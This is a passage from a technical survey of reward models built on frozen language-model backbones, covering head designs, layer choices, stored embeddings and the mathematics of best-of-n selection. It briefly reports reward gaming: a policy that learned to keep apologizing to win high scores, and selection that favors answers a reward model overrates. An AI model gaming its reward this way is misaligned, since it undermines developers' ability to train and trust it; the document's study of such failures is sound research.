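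With 400,000 training pairs, the frozen model was less accurate than the trained model on all three tests. Fifty times as much data raised the frozen model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback by 1.6 points and the trained model's by 6 points. The frozen model had stopped improving on that test by 40,000 pairs, which suggests that its hidden states limited it, rather than a shortage of labels.

The frozen model had a nonlinear head, which is more flexible than a single weight vector, and the trained one used LoRA with rank-32 matrices instead of full fine-tuning. So with plenty of data, the gap between a linear head on a frozen backbone and a fully fine-tuned model could well be larger than the table shows. On the other hand, developers can choose which layer the head reads, and a different layer might have given the frozen model's head better features.

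A reward model with a frozen base can rank even its own training pairs poorly. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, needed a small reward model to compare reinforcement learning algorithms on a single desktop graphics card. They froze a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and trained a nonlinear head with about a million weights on 8,000 pairs. After three passes through the data, the reward model ranked 60 to 61 percent of those pairs correctly. Such low accuracy on the training pairs rules out overfitting as the cause. The hidden states may have been hard to use, the labels noisy or the training too short.

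This makes the reward model's scores weaker evidence about the algorithms. In one comparison, the new algorithm's policy scored 0.305 higher on average than the standard one's. Even taken at face value, that difference means people would prefer the higher-scoring response only 58 percent of the time. Rane and colleagues present the scores as training measurements, not as evidence of what people would prefer.

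### Training the backbone without losing its features

Yang and colleagues' remedy lets the backbone change but keeps its hidden states useful for writing text. They leave the language model's output layer in place next to the scalar head, so that both use the same hidden states, and minimize

(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text.

L_reward is the Bradley–Terry loss. In the simplest version, L_text falls as the output layer gives the chosen response a higher probability. If training changed the hidden states so much that they no longer predicted text, L_text would rise and push them back. The default weight α is only 0.01.

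The derivation starts from a worst-case policy, one that exploits whatever the reward model overrates. The reward model is then trained to limit how much such a policy could gain. Under some assumptions, this adds two text losses to the Bradley–Terry loss. One is close to the simple version above. The other comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The simple version takes the least compute and was the most reliable in the paper's tests.

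With 40,000 pairs, the text loss raised accuracy by 2.7 points on Unified-Feedback and 8.4 points on HHH-Alignment. The distortion theory would predict the larger gain on unfamiliar data, although the text loss could also help by discouraging overfitting. On RewardBench, the text loss raised the accuracy of a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral from 68.2 to 78.3 percent with 40,000 pairs, and from 76.3 to 79.5 percent with 400,000. It also helped a fully fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which reached 87.0 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for an earlier model with the same backbone and data.

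They also tested the reward models in best-of-n selection, with up to 405 responses per prompt and a separate reward model standing in for human judgment. With the 7-billion-parameter backbone, responses picked by the reward model trained with the text loss gained about 1.5 points on the separate model's scale, and those picked by the ordinary reward model gained about 0.5.

A later test of the remedy had mixed results. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained reward models on 400,000 pairs from the same collection, using Llama backbones with 8 and 3 billion parameters. They compared ordinary training with a frozen backbone under a nonlinear head, and with Yang's text loss:

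| Backbone | Method | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Trained | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| 8 billion | Frozen | 66.6 | 74.9 | 77.5 |
| 8 billion | Trained, with text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
| 3 billion | Trained | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| 3 billion | Frozen | 63.0 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 billion | Trained, with text loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |

The text loss helped on all three tests with the larger backbone and hurt on all three with the smaller one. It probably needs tuning for each model.

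The effect of freezing also depended on the backbone. The frozen 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than its unfrozen counterpart on both out-of-distribution tests, even with 400,000 training pairs, while the frozen 3-billion-parameter model scored lower than its counterpart on every test. On Unified-Feedback, freezing lowered accuracy by 2.7 points at 8 billion parameters, 5.3 at 3 billion, and 8.3 in Yang's experiment at 2 billion. The hidden states of larger models may already contain more of what a preference head needs, but three models from two papers with different training setups provide no more than a hint of this.

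### Cheap experiments on stored hidden states

Freezing the backbone also lets researchers share its hidden states. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen et al., 2025) argues that much research on reward models should use stored hidden states, which it calls embeddings. Other groups can then download the same hidden states, repeat an experiment on an ordinary computer and see whether they get the same result.

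With 10,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples, a small neural network took 28 seconds to train and test on a CPU, not counting the time to compute the hidden states once. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model with LoRA took 79 minutes on a GPU. For best-of-n, testing takes even longer than training. Picking the best of 500 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, for three policies and two tasks, requires scoring 6 million responses. This would take a 2-billion-parameter reward model an estimated 100-plus GPU hours, while a small network can score a million stored responses in about a minute.

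Training only the head takes little compute, so researchers can repeat experiments often enough to separate real effects from chance. One study of averaging several reward models covered two types of scorer, two tasks, three policies, four levels of label quality and five dataset sizes. That makes 240 combinations, each with ten models to average and five repeats. If the researchers ran every combination, they trained 12,000 reward models, which would be infeasible with full fine-tuning.

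The accuracy of scorers on stored hidden states depended on the labels. Sun and colleagues generated labels with an existing reward model, then added errors to between 5 and 45 percent of them. When labels were few or unreliable, the scorers matched or beat Gemma with LoRA. They also matched it on harmlessness. Gemma was better on helpfulness, and it gained more as the labels became more numerous and accurate. This agrees with Yang's results, where the frozen model was closest to the trained one with the smallest dataset. Sun's study is limited because every label came from a reward model, whose mistakes may be more regular than people's.

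Sun and colleagues also point out that a language model already computes hidden states when it writes a response. A head that uses those hidden states can score the response with almost no extra computation, whereas an ordinary reward model has to process the whole text again. That would be an advantage for best-of-n, but only if the policy and the backbone are the same frozen model. Their own experiments mostly didn't meet this condition, because they used Gemma 2B to compute all the hidden states, while two of their three policies were larger models.

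### Freezing a backbone that already judges responses

The frozen backbones described so far were language models trained to write text. A developer can also freeze the backbone of a finished reward model and add to it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta did this to build a reward model that judges answers about images. Meta froze the language layers from its text reward model, then trained the image encoder and the cross-attention layers, which pass information from the image to the language layers.

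Freezing the language layers generally made the model more accurate, especially where a judgment depended on knowledge or the quality of the writing. Meta gives no figures for this comparison. The result fits the idea that further training on image questions might have damaged useful skills the language layers already had. The team also added a small penalty on the squared scores to keep them from drifting, since the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix their zero point.

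Freezing also makes it practical to update a reward model while a policy trains. Ziegler and colleagues did this with new human comparisons and full retraining, which is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates only the parts above the backbone after each round of policy training. The paper argues that the head is more likely to be the weak point because it has learned only from preference data, while the backbone has learned general features from a huge amount of text.

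Their simplest version updates only the head and uses no new human labels. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the ones the reward model scores highest and lowest become the chosen and rejected responses. On dialogue, this raised the policies' length-corrected win rates, as judged by an AI, by 0.8 to 2.6 points compared with leaving the reward model unchanged. On summarization, win rates fell from about 75 to 67 percent.

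A likely reason is that the reward model produced the labels itself. Training on its own rankings mostly makes a reward model more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and a policy that kept apologizing to get those scores. Updating the head on its own labels would tend to strengthen that mistake.

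Their full method also gives the reward model the policy's own hidden states. A small cross-attention module combines these with the reward model's hidden state before the head computes a score, and the team trains only this module and the head. Dialogue win rates were 2.9 to 6.1 points higher than with an unchanged reward model, and the summarization win rate reached about 81 percent. The labels still came from the reward model's own scores, so the improvement seems to come from the policy's hidden states. When the team replaced them with random noise in one dialogue experiment, the win rate dropped from 34.5 to 25.4 percent, below the 28.4 percent with an unchanged reward model.

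## 2024–2026: which frozen features the head should read

A head on a frozen backbone can use only information already in the hidden states, but there are many hidden states to choose from. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so a 500-token response produces 16,000 hidden states, and the default scalar head reads one. Since 2024, researchers have tried other layers, averages over tokens, backbones trained on preferences before freezing, and several heads instead of one. Most of these choices have changed accuracy by only a point or two, and the data used to train the heads has probably mattered more.

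### Nineteen heads on a frozen reward model

The first widely used reward model of this kind was ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model). Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model already trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, froze its backbone, and put 19 linear heads on the last layer's hidden state at the last token.

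Each head predicts a rating for one attribute, such as helpfulness, honesty, code readability or verbosity. The ratings came from eight datasets, some rated by people and some by GPT-4. The team preferred ratings to preference pairs because a pair doesn't record how much better one response was than the other. The team fitted the heads, about 78,000 weights in total, by linear regression on stored hidden states, using a CPU.

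Best-of-n needs one number, so ArmoRM has to combine the 19 ratings. A small network called a gate reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1. The score is

R(x, y) = Σ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y),

where gᵢ is the gate's weight for attribute i and r′ᵢ is the predicted rating after a correction for length. The gate can weight safety heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a math problem. A single linear head can't do this. The team trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million preference pairs and kept everything else frozen.

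The length correction was necessary because most of the attributes were correlated with verbosity, and a gate without negative weights would have passed that bias on to the score. The team subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each rating:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity.

Each λᵢ is set so that the corrected rating has zero correlation with predicted verbosity on one reference dataset. This removes the bias on average for that dataset, but some may remain for particular kinds of prompts, or for a policy whose responses are very different from those in the dataset.

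On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a 340-billion-parameter reward model. Most of the gain came from reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat comparisons (65.1 to 76.8), while ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The heads and gate were trained on their own data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the design.

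Other researchers have used ArmoRM as a ready-made reward model. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combined pairs of ArmoRM's attribute scores to create preference data for training a policy. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) used ArmoRM's score to choose among rewrites of a text.

### Adapting the backbone before freezing it

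ArmoRM's backbone had been trained on preference pairs before the team froze it. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this training helps. They built ProbeRM from versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

They first trained LoRA matrices and a scalar head with the Bradley–Terry loss on 95,017 preference pairs, which produced an ordinary scalar reward model. They then froze the backbone, LoRA matrices included, and fitted five new linear heads to it.

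The new heads learned from ratings instead of preferences. Two teacher models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, used a 1-to-5 scale to rate both responses in 9,400 of the pairs on accuracy, instruction following, clarity, coverage and faithfulness to the context. The heads were trained to predict the teachers' average rating. The teachers followed a rubric of 25 criteria, which GPT-6.1-Sol had condensed from rubrics written for just 70 preference pairs.

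The heads read six layers (10, 15, 21, 26, 31 and 36). From each layer they take the hidden state at the end-of-turn marker and the average hidden state over the answer's tokens. That makes 12 lists of numbers, or 49,152 numbers in all for the larger model. Head k computes

s_k = 1 + 4 · σ(w_k · z + b_k),

where z contains those numbers, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sigmoid keeps the result between 1 and 5. The final score is the plain average of the five heads.

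The table gives average scores on four benchmarks. Three are public, and the fourth has 1,000 pairs of responses from educational apps, judged by teachers.

| Version of ProbeRM | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| No adaptation before freezing | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Adapted scalar model alone | 61.25 | 62.46 |
| Last layer only | 65.18 | 67.88 |
| End-of-turn state only | 65.31 | 67.68 |
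| Average over tokens only | 63.95 | 65.86 |
| One head for the average rating | 65.85 | 66.98 |

Performance was 1.3 points lower without the adaptation at 4 billion parameters and 2.1 points lower at 8 billion. Even so, heads on a backbone never trained on preference pairs beat the adapted scalar model by about 3.5 points at both sizes.

The experiment doesn't show that frozen features beat full training, because the five heads learned from the teachers' ratings, which the scalar model never had. The full version's gain over the scalar model, 4.8 points at the smaller size and 5.6 at the larger, therefore combines the effects of new supervision and a new way of reading the hidden states. Removing the extra layers, the averages over tokens or the separate heads reduced the gain by at most 1.1 points each, so most of it probably came from the ratings. A fairer test would train the LoRA matrices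 on the same ratings.

The small differences in the table also need caution, because at these benchmark sizes sampling error alone gives each average a standard error of very roughly 0.7 points. Comparisons between versions tested on the same items are more precise. Skywork, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model, scored higher than the larger ProbeRM on RewardBench 2 (71.5 versus 69.5), but its average over the four benchmarks was lower (64.7).

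Other evidence suggests that adaptation makes preferences easier to read. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze a range of reward models and chat models and trained linear classifiers on their final hidden states. The classifiers labeled responses on six attributes, for example as helpful or unhelpful. They averaged 76.4 percent accuracy on a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters and 71.8 percent on the Llama 3 chat model of the same size.

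But adaptation may also remove information. UltraRM, a reward model based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was trained on data that rates responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, but not for harm. Classifiers on UltraRM recognized helpfulness better than classifiers on the Llama 2 chat model (74.5 against 61.3 percent) but recognized harm far worse (54.5 against 78.1 percent). A classifier on a reward model from a different family also scored exactly 54.5 percent on harm, so both classifiers may have given the most common label every time. The chat model's safety training could also explain part of the gap. Even so, a developer adding a safety head to a frozen reward model should check that the model's hidden states still distinguish harmful responses.

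### Which layer

So far, the choice of layer has usually made little difference, at least within the upper half of the model. A middle layer might still suit a preference head better, because the final layers of a language model arrange the hidden state for predicting the next token.

In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used linear classifiers on Llama's hidden states to predict whether its solution to a math problem was correct. Accuracy was about 80 percent at every layer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) also reports little difference between layers, in this case for estimating expected reward from the hidden states of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.81 at layer 1 and never rose above 0.83. Since layer 1 does almost as well as any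 later layer, much of the signal is probably in fairly simple features of the text, such as how hard the problem looks.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, found that the best layer varied more. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, layer 13, halfway up, was the best on average across three datasets. For the 9-billion-parameter version, they could test only three layers, and layer 31 of 42, the highest of the three, did best. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that depth also matters in frozen models that process images.

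The last layer is a more natural choice when the backbone has already been trained as a reward model, because the training loss has shaped that layer for scoring. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, tracks the score gap between two responses from layer to layer. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way up, around layer 29 of 32. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier on average, but the layer varied much more between pairs. A head trained on an earlier layer might still find a usable signal there. But reward-model training of the backbone may explain why ProbeRM lost only 0.8 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.2 at 8 billion when its heads read just the last layer.

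### The last token or an average

*You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that scores several responses in one run. It reads each response's last token for the usual reason that this token can draw on the whole response. But ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model to store an assessment of the response there. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens keeps weak signals that are spread across many of them, such as tone, but dilutes local ones. If one wrong digit changes the hidden state at a single token, averaging over 500 tokens shrinks that change to 1/500 of its size.

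In ProbeRM, heads that read only the end-of-turn state did clearly better than heads that read only the average. Reading both added 0.7 points over the end-of-turn state alone at the smaller size and 0.4 at the larger.

Results from related tasks are mixed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares ways of detecting concepts such as sentiment in text. Averaging across tokens detected sentiment slightly better than using the last token in all three models tested, but the differences were not statistically significant. Taking the highest value across tokens was worse in every case.

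Averaging worked much better than reading the last token in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), where the task is to find the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. On one benchmark, averaging over a step's tokens found the right step 39 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the last token alone. The paper explains the gap by saying that the last token's hidden state mostly reflects what comes next. This may be less of a problem for a reward model, which reads the marker at the end of a finished response instead of a token in the middle of a long record.

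*AdaJudge* (2026) uses separate heads to score the last token's features, the average over tokens and a weighted average with learned weights, then combines the three scores in proportions that depend on the prompt.

### One head or several

Averaging several heads doesn't necessarily rank responses better than using one. If the heads are linear and least squares fits them all to the same hidden states, the average of five heads is the same head that least squares would fit to the average rating. ProbeRM's heads differ from this case because they use a sigmoid and a different loss and are tuned separately. Replacing them with one head lowered the score by 0.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 1.1 at 8 billion. ArmoRM's gate could in principle make a bigger difference because it changes the weights from prompt to prompt.

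Separate heads make a score easier to inspect. Wang, Wu and colleagues took 200 good responses and had a language model damage each one in five ways, and people checked the edits. The matching head's score fell the most on average for each quality the edits targeted. The heads weren't independent, though, since edits that damaged clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86.

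In the same test, edits that introduced inaccuracies lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5. The edits may not have been equally severe, but if this pattern is general, a clear response with a factual error could easily outscore an accurate one that's a little untidy.

Heads trained on ratings can also give scores a fixed scale, as long as the teachers rate consistently across topics. Rejecting outputs below a threshold requires such a scale, and Bradley–Terry scores lack one. The benchmarks for ProbeRM compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't test whether scores are comparable across prompts.

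The extra heads add little computation. The 8-billion-parameter ProbeRM took 11 to 23 percent longer than ordinary scalar reward models to score the four benchmarks. It was about 20 times as fast as AutoRubric, which has a language model of the same size write out its judgments.

A developer can get several heads without ratings. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in each of about 550,000 preference pairs. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences varied most, and treated each direction as a head. For a new user, they weighted each head by how well it predicted a small sample of that user's choices.

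On a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, one of the top 100 heads ranked 96 percent of pairs about humor correctly, compared with 69 percent for a single trained head. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because it uses the test results to pick the best of 100 heads. With a little over 80 pairs per category, the best of 100 random guessers would score around 64 percent, so luck can't explain the humor result but could inflate smaller gains. On RewardBench as a whole, the best head scored 73.5 percent and the trained head 73.3 percent.

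### Picking directions with a sparse autoencoder

SparseRM narrows what the head reads within a single hidden state. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions often correspond to something recognizable, such as a topic or tone.

Liu and colleagues counted how often each direction was active in chosen and rejected responses. They kept the 128 directions most skewed toward chosen responses and the 128 most skewed toward rejected responses. For a new response, they multiply its hidden state by each of the 256 directions and pass the results to a small nonlinear head with about 130,000 weights. They trained the head on about 1,000 preference pairs per task.

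With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the backbone, SparseRM ranked 94.4 percent of pairs correctly on a safety dataset, 90.2 percent on a dataset of attempts to provoke harmful answers and 93.6 percent on a test of truthfulness. With 256 random directions instead, accuracy was 93.0, 88.0 and 90.7 percent, so choosing the directions carefully added only 1.4 to 2.9 points. A head that read the entire hidden state matched or very slightly beat SparseRM on all three.

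Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalize better to new kinds of text. When they used each scorer to filter a policy's training pairs, policies trained on the pairs SparseRM kept scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained on the pairs kept by the head that read all the features. With test sets of about 1,000 items or fewer, differences this small could be due to chance.

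### Scoring with the policy's own hidden states

Guo and colleagues built a scorer called SWIFT that reuses the hidden states a policy computes while writing a response. It reads every layer at every token. Each token's hidden states are joined into one list, h_t, and a linear layer turns the list into a reward r_t and a gate value g_t between 0 and 1. The response's score is the weighted average

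R = Σ g_t · r_t / Σ g_t.

SWIFT's gate learns how much weight to give each token, instead of using only the last token or averaging all tokens equally. Numbers, words like "answer" and the end-of-turn marker made large positive or negative contributions to the score. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, removing the gate lowered average accuracy from 57.5 to 54.8 percent.

SWIFT learns from labels marking whether the final answer was correct, so it predicts correctness rather than human preference. Guo and colleagues tested it in best-of-n selection with three policies of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over the policies and over 4, 16 and 64 samples per question. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, AQuA-RAT contains algebra problems, and the task in HellaSwag is to choose the most plausible continuation of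 a text.

| Scorer | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA-RAT | Code comprehension | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 57.5 | 89.0 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 80.8 |
| Eurus 7B, fine-tuned | 51.1 | 88.4 | 67.9 | 63.7 | 77.8 |
| Skywork 8B | 52.9 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 70.2 |

Using SWIFT to choose the best of 64 responses from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 raised accuracy on MATH from 47.2 to 62.6 percent, compared with 53.4 percent using Skywork.

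Skywork is a general-purpose reward model, while SWIFT had training data for each policy and task, so the fairer comparison is with Eurus, a reward model that the team fine-tuned on the same questions and responses. SWIFT was ahead by 3 to 8 points on four of the five datasets. On GSM8K the difference was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with 500 test questions. The fine-tuning was also fairly light, with very small LoRA matrices and only one pair of correct and incorrect responses per question, while SWIFT could learn from all eight responses.

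SWIFT has about 270,000 weights for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, less than 0.005 percent as many as the reward models it was compared with, and takes far less time and computation to score a response. Training it requires 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight responses each. But at two bytes per number, the hidden states from every layer take up about 135 megabytes for a 500-token response, so storing them for 48,000 responses of that length would take about 6.5 terabytes. Using only four layers would cut this to about 0.8 terabytes, and it barely affected average accuracy on the three math datasets (74.5 percent, against 74.6 with all layers).

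A scorer that reads the policy's own hidden states has to be retrained for every policy, and its results can vary a lot between policies. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) put a linear classifier on every layer of the policy at the last token and combined the classifiers with a gate to judge safety. Best-of-n selection reduced the average share of unsafe responses from 41.1 to 25.1 percent with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 38.4 to 36.3 percent with the 13-billion-parameter version. When they trained the policy itself, they updated the scorer on every batch, because the training could shift the hidden states the scorer relied on.

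Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, put a reward head on the language model that generates the responses, a design they call Direct Preference Heads. They trained a 551-million-parameter model and its head together. On multiple-choice tests, choosing the answer with the highest head score worked better than choosing the answer to which the same model assigned the highest probability. This held for language understanding (75.0 against 72.7), commonsense reasoning (60.2 against 57.1) and reading comprehension (62.5 against 61.6).

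The results were very different when Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović froze the language model. On a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, a trained head raised the language understanding score from 47.0 to 59.2 but lowered reading comprehension from 68.1 to 46.6. They conclude that the frozen hidden states lacked the features needed to judge answers about long passages, although they also found that heads on frozen models learned more slowly. The head used only the final hidden state, while the model's own probabilities take every token of an answer into account. Starting from the chat version of Qwen reduced the drop in reading comprehension from 21.6 to 14.1 points, another sign that adapting a model before freezing it helps.

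## 2020–2024: keeping the best of n samples and rejecting low scores

A developer can use a scorer to keep the best of several responses, discard responses that score too low, or choose examples for training the policy. These methods use only the final scores, so they work the same way whether the backbone is frozen or trained. Most published results come from reward models with trained backbones.

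### Best-of-n at answer time

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, needs no training beyond the reward model's. But generating each answer takes n times as much computation, and the reward model has to score all n responses. A developer can generate the responses in parallel, so the user waits only a little longer than for one response.

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n in 2020 as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, drawing up to 512 summaries per post. They also sent some of the selected summaries to labelers and added the comparisons to the training data for later reward models. That data therefore included some of the text that hard selection tends to pick.

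The method also did better than reinforcement learning in a much larger system. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the 175-billion-parameter model to a single answer from it 68 percent of the time. They preferred answers from a policy trained with reinforcement learning against the same reward model to that single answer 58 percent of the time. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time. One likely reason for the method's success is that the 64 attempts visit different websites, and the reward model scores each attempt using what it found. In the same year, Cobbe and colleagues applied the idea to math word problems, using a scorer called a verifier to predict whether a solution is correct.

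The gains depend on how good the policy already is and how much its responses vary. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs up each answer with a quote from a web page. Human raters checked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed both checks.

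| Policy | Factual questions, one answer | Factual questions, best of 64 | Explanations, one answer | Explanations, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on good examples | 50.4 | 80.0 | 36.4 | 57.9 (of 64) |
| Also trained with reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 74.8 | 46.3 | 66.9 (of 16) |

Reinforcement learning helped when the system wrote only one answer, but on factual questions the simpler policy without it did better when each could choose from 64 answers. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the answers more alike, so there was less variety to choose from. With only about 120 questions in each test, a gap of five points could also be due to chance.

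Developers can restore some variety by raising the temperature. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, found that after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the highest scores among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. The best temperature changed during training, so the team had to keep adjusting it.

### The probability that a response wins

Which response best-of-n returns depends only on the order of the scores. Assume that no two responses have the same score. For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y if none of the n draws scores higher than y and at least one of them is y. The chance that no draw scores higher is F(y)ⁿ. This includes the cases in which every draw scores strictly lower, which have probability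 F⁻(y)ⁿ and have to be subtracted:

P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula and uses it to study how much selection changes a policy.

Suppose the policy answers the egg question with the vague answer 50 percent of the time, a decent one 30 percent of the time and the six-minute answer 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores them in that order from lowest to highest. With n = 4, the six-minute answer is selected with probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59, the decent answer with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.35, and the vague one with probability 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06. Compared with a single sample, the chance of returning the best answer nearly triples, and the chance of returning the worst falls to an eighth of what it was.

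A real policy has so many possible responses that percentiles are easier to work with. Let u be a response's percentile in the policy's score distribution, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws lands below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·u^(n−1) and its average percentile is n/(n + 1).

The average position is also the chance that the selected response scores higher than a fresh single draw, which is 98 percent at n = 64. But people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single answers 68 percent of the time. Some of that gap comes from people disagreeing with one another about similar answers, and some from errors in the reward model.

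### How far selection moves the policy

The same density gives the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy. At position u, selection multiplies the original probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the selected responses:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln u averages −1/n for the winner. The table also shows how far above average the winning score would be if a policy's scores followed a normal distribution.

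| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average percentile of the winner | Winning score, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98 | 2.3 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 99.8 | 3.0 |

Each additional sample raises the best score by less than the one before. Going from 4 samples to 16 raises it by about 0.7 standard deviations, and going from 64 to 512 raises it by about the same amount.

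The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n, not on the reward model. Best-of-16 moves the policy by 1.84 nats whether the reward model is excellent or gives every possible response a fixed random score. The KL divergence therefore measures how hard the developer selected, but not whether the selection improved the responses.

Many papers, including Stiennon's, treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound, and that it is exact only when no single response has a noticeable probability. If every response has a probability of at most δ, the formula overstates the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and no response more likely than one in a million, the error is at most 0.0005 nats. For the same policy at n = 512, the formula could be off by as much as half a nat, although the actual error may be much smaller.

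The formula greatly overestimates the divergence for short answers. If a policy says "yes" and "no" equally often, selection can at most make it always say one of them, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. In the egg example with three answers, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.56 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the probability that the policy assigned to the selected response. This estimate never exceeds the formula's value, and it averages 0.61 nats in the egg example.

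Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, best-of-n can't move a policy very far. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in summarization and similar tasks, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence. Stiennon's final 6.7-billion-parameter policy was 14 nats from its starting point, which would take more than 3 million samples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true quality can still fall as n grows.

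### One batch of responses for every n

Nakano and colleagues measured how quality changes with n by using the same batch of responses for every n, which avoids generating 64 new responses for each test of best-of-64.

For each prompt, the developer draws N responses, where N is at least the largest n of interest. They score each response with the reward model and with a better measure of quality, such as human ratings. Then they rank the responses by reward model score, from 1 (lowest) to N (highest).

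Now consider every possible group of n responses from the batch. The response ranked i wins a group if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. There are C(i − 1, n − 1) such groups out of C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. So the estimated quality of best-of-n is

Q(n) = Σ qᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where qᵢ is the measured quality of the response ranked i and the sum runs from i = n to N.

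Suppose a batch has four responses whose true qualities, from lowest to highest reward model score, are 3, 6, 8 and 5. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The response with quality 6 has the higher score in one pair, the one with quality 8 in two, and the one with quality 5 in three, so the estimate is (6 + 2·8 + 3·5)/6 ≈ 6.2. For n = 1, 3 and 4 the estimates are 5.5, 5.75 and 5. In this example, choosing the higher-scoring of two responses improves on picking one at random, but choosing the highest-scoring of all four does worse, because that response is only third best.

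A batch of 64 contains about 490 trillion groups of 16, and the formula averages over all of them after a single sort. Because the groups overlap heavily, they provide far less information than the same number of independent groups would. When n = N, the only group is the whole batch, so the estimate for each prompt depends on one selected response, and a precise estimate requires many prompts.

Nakano and colleagues measured answer quality with a second reward model trained on separate data. Its scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected the second model to overestimate quality at much larger n, because strong enough selection would eventually favor answers that both reward models overrate.

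### Rejecting everything below a threshold

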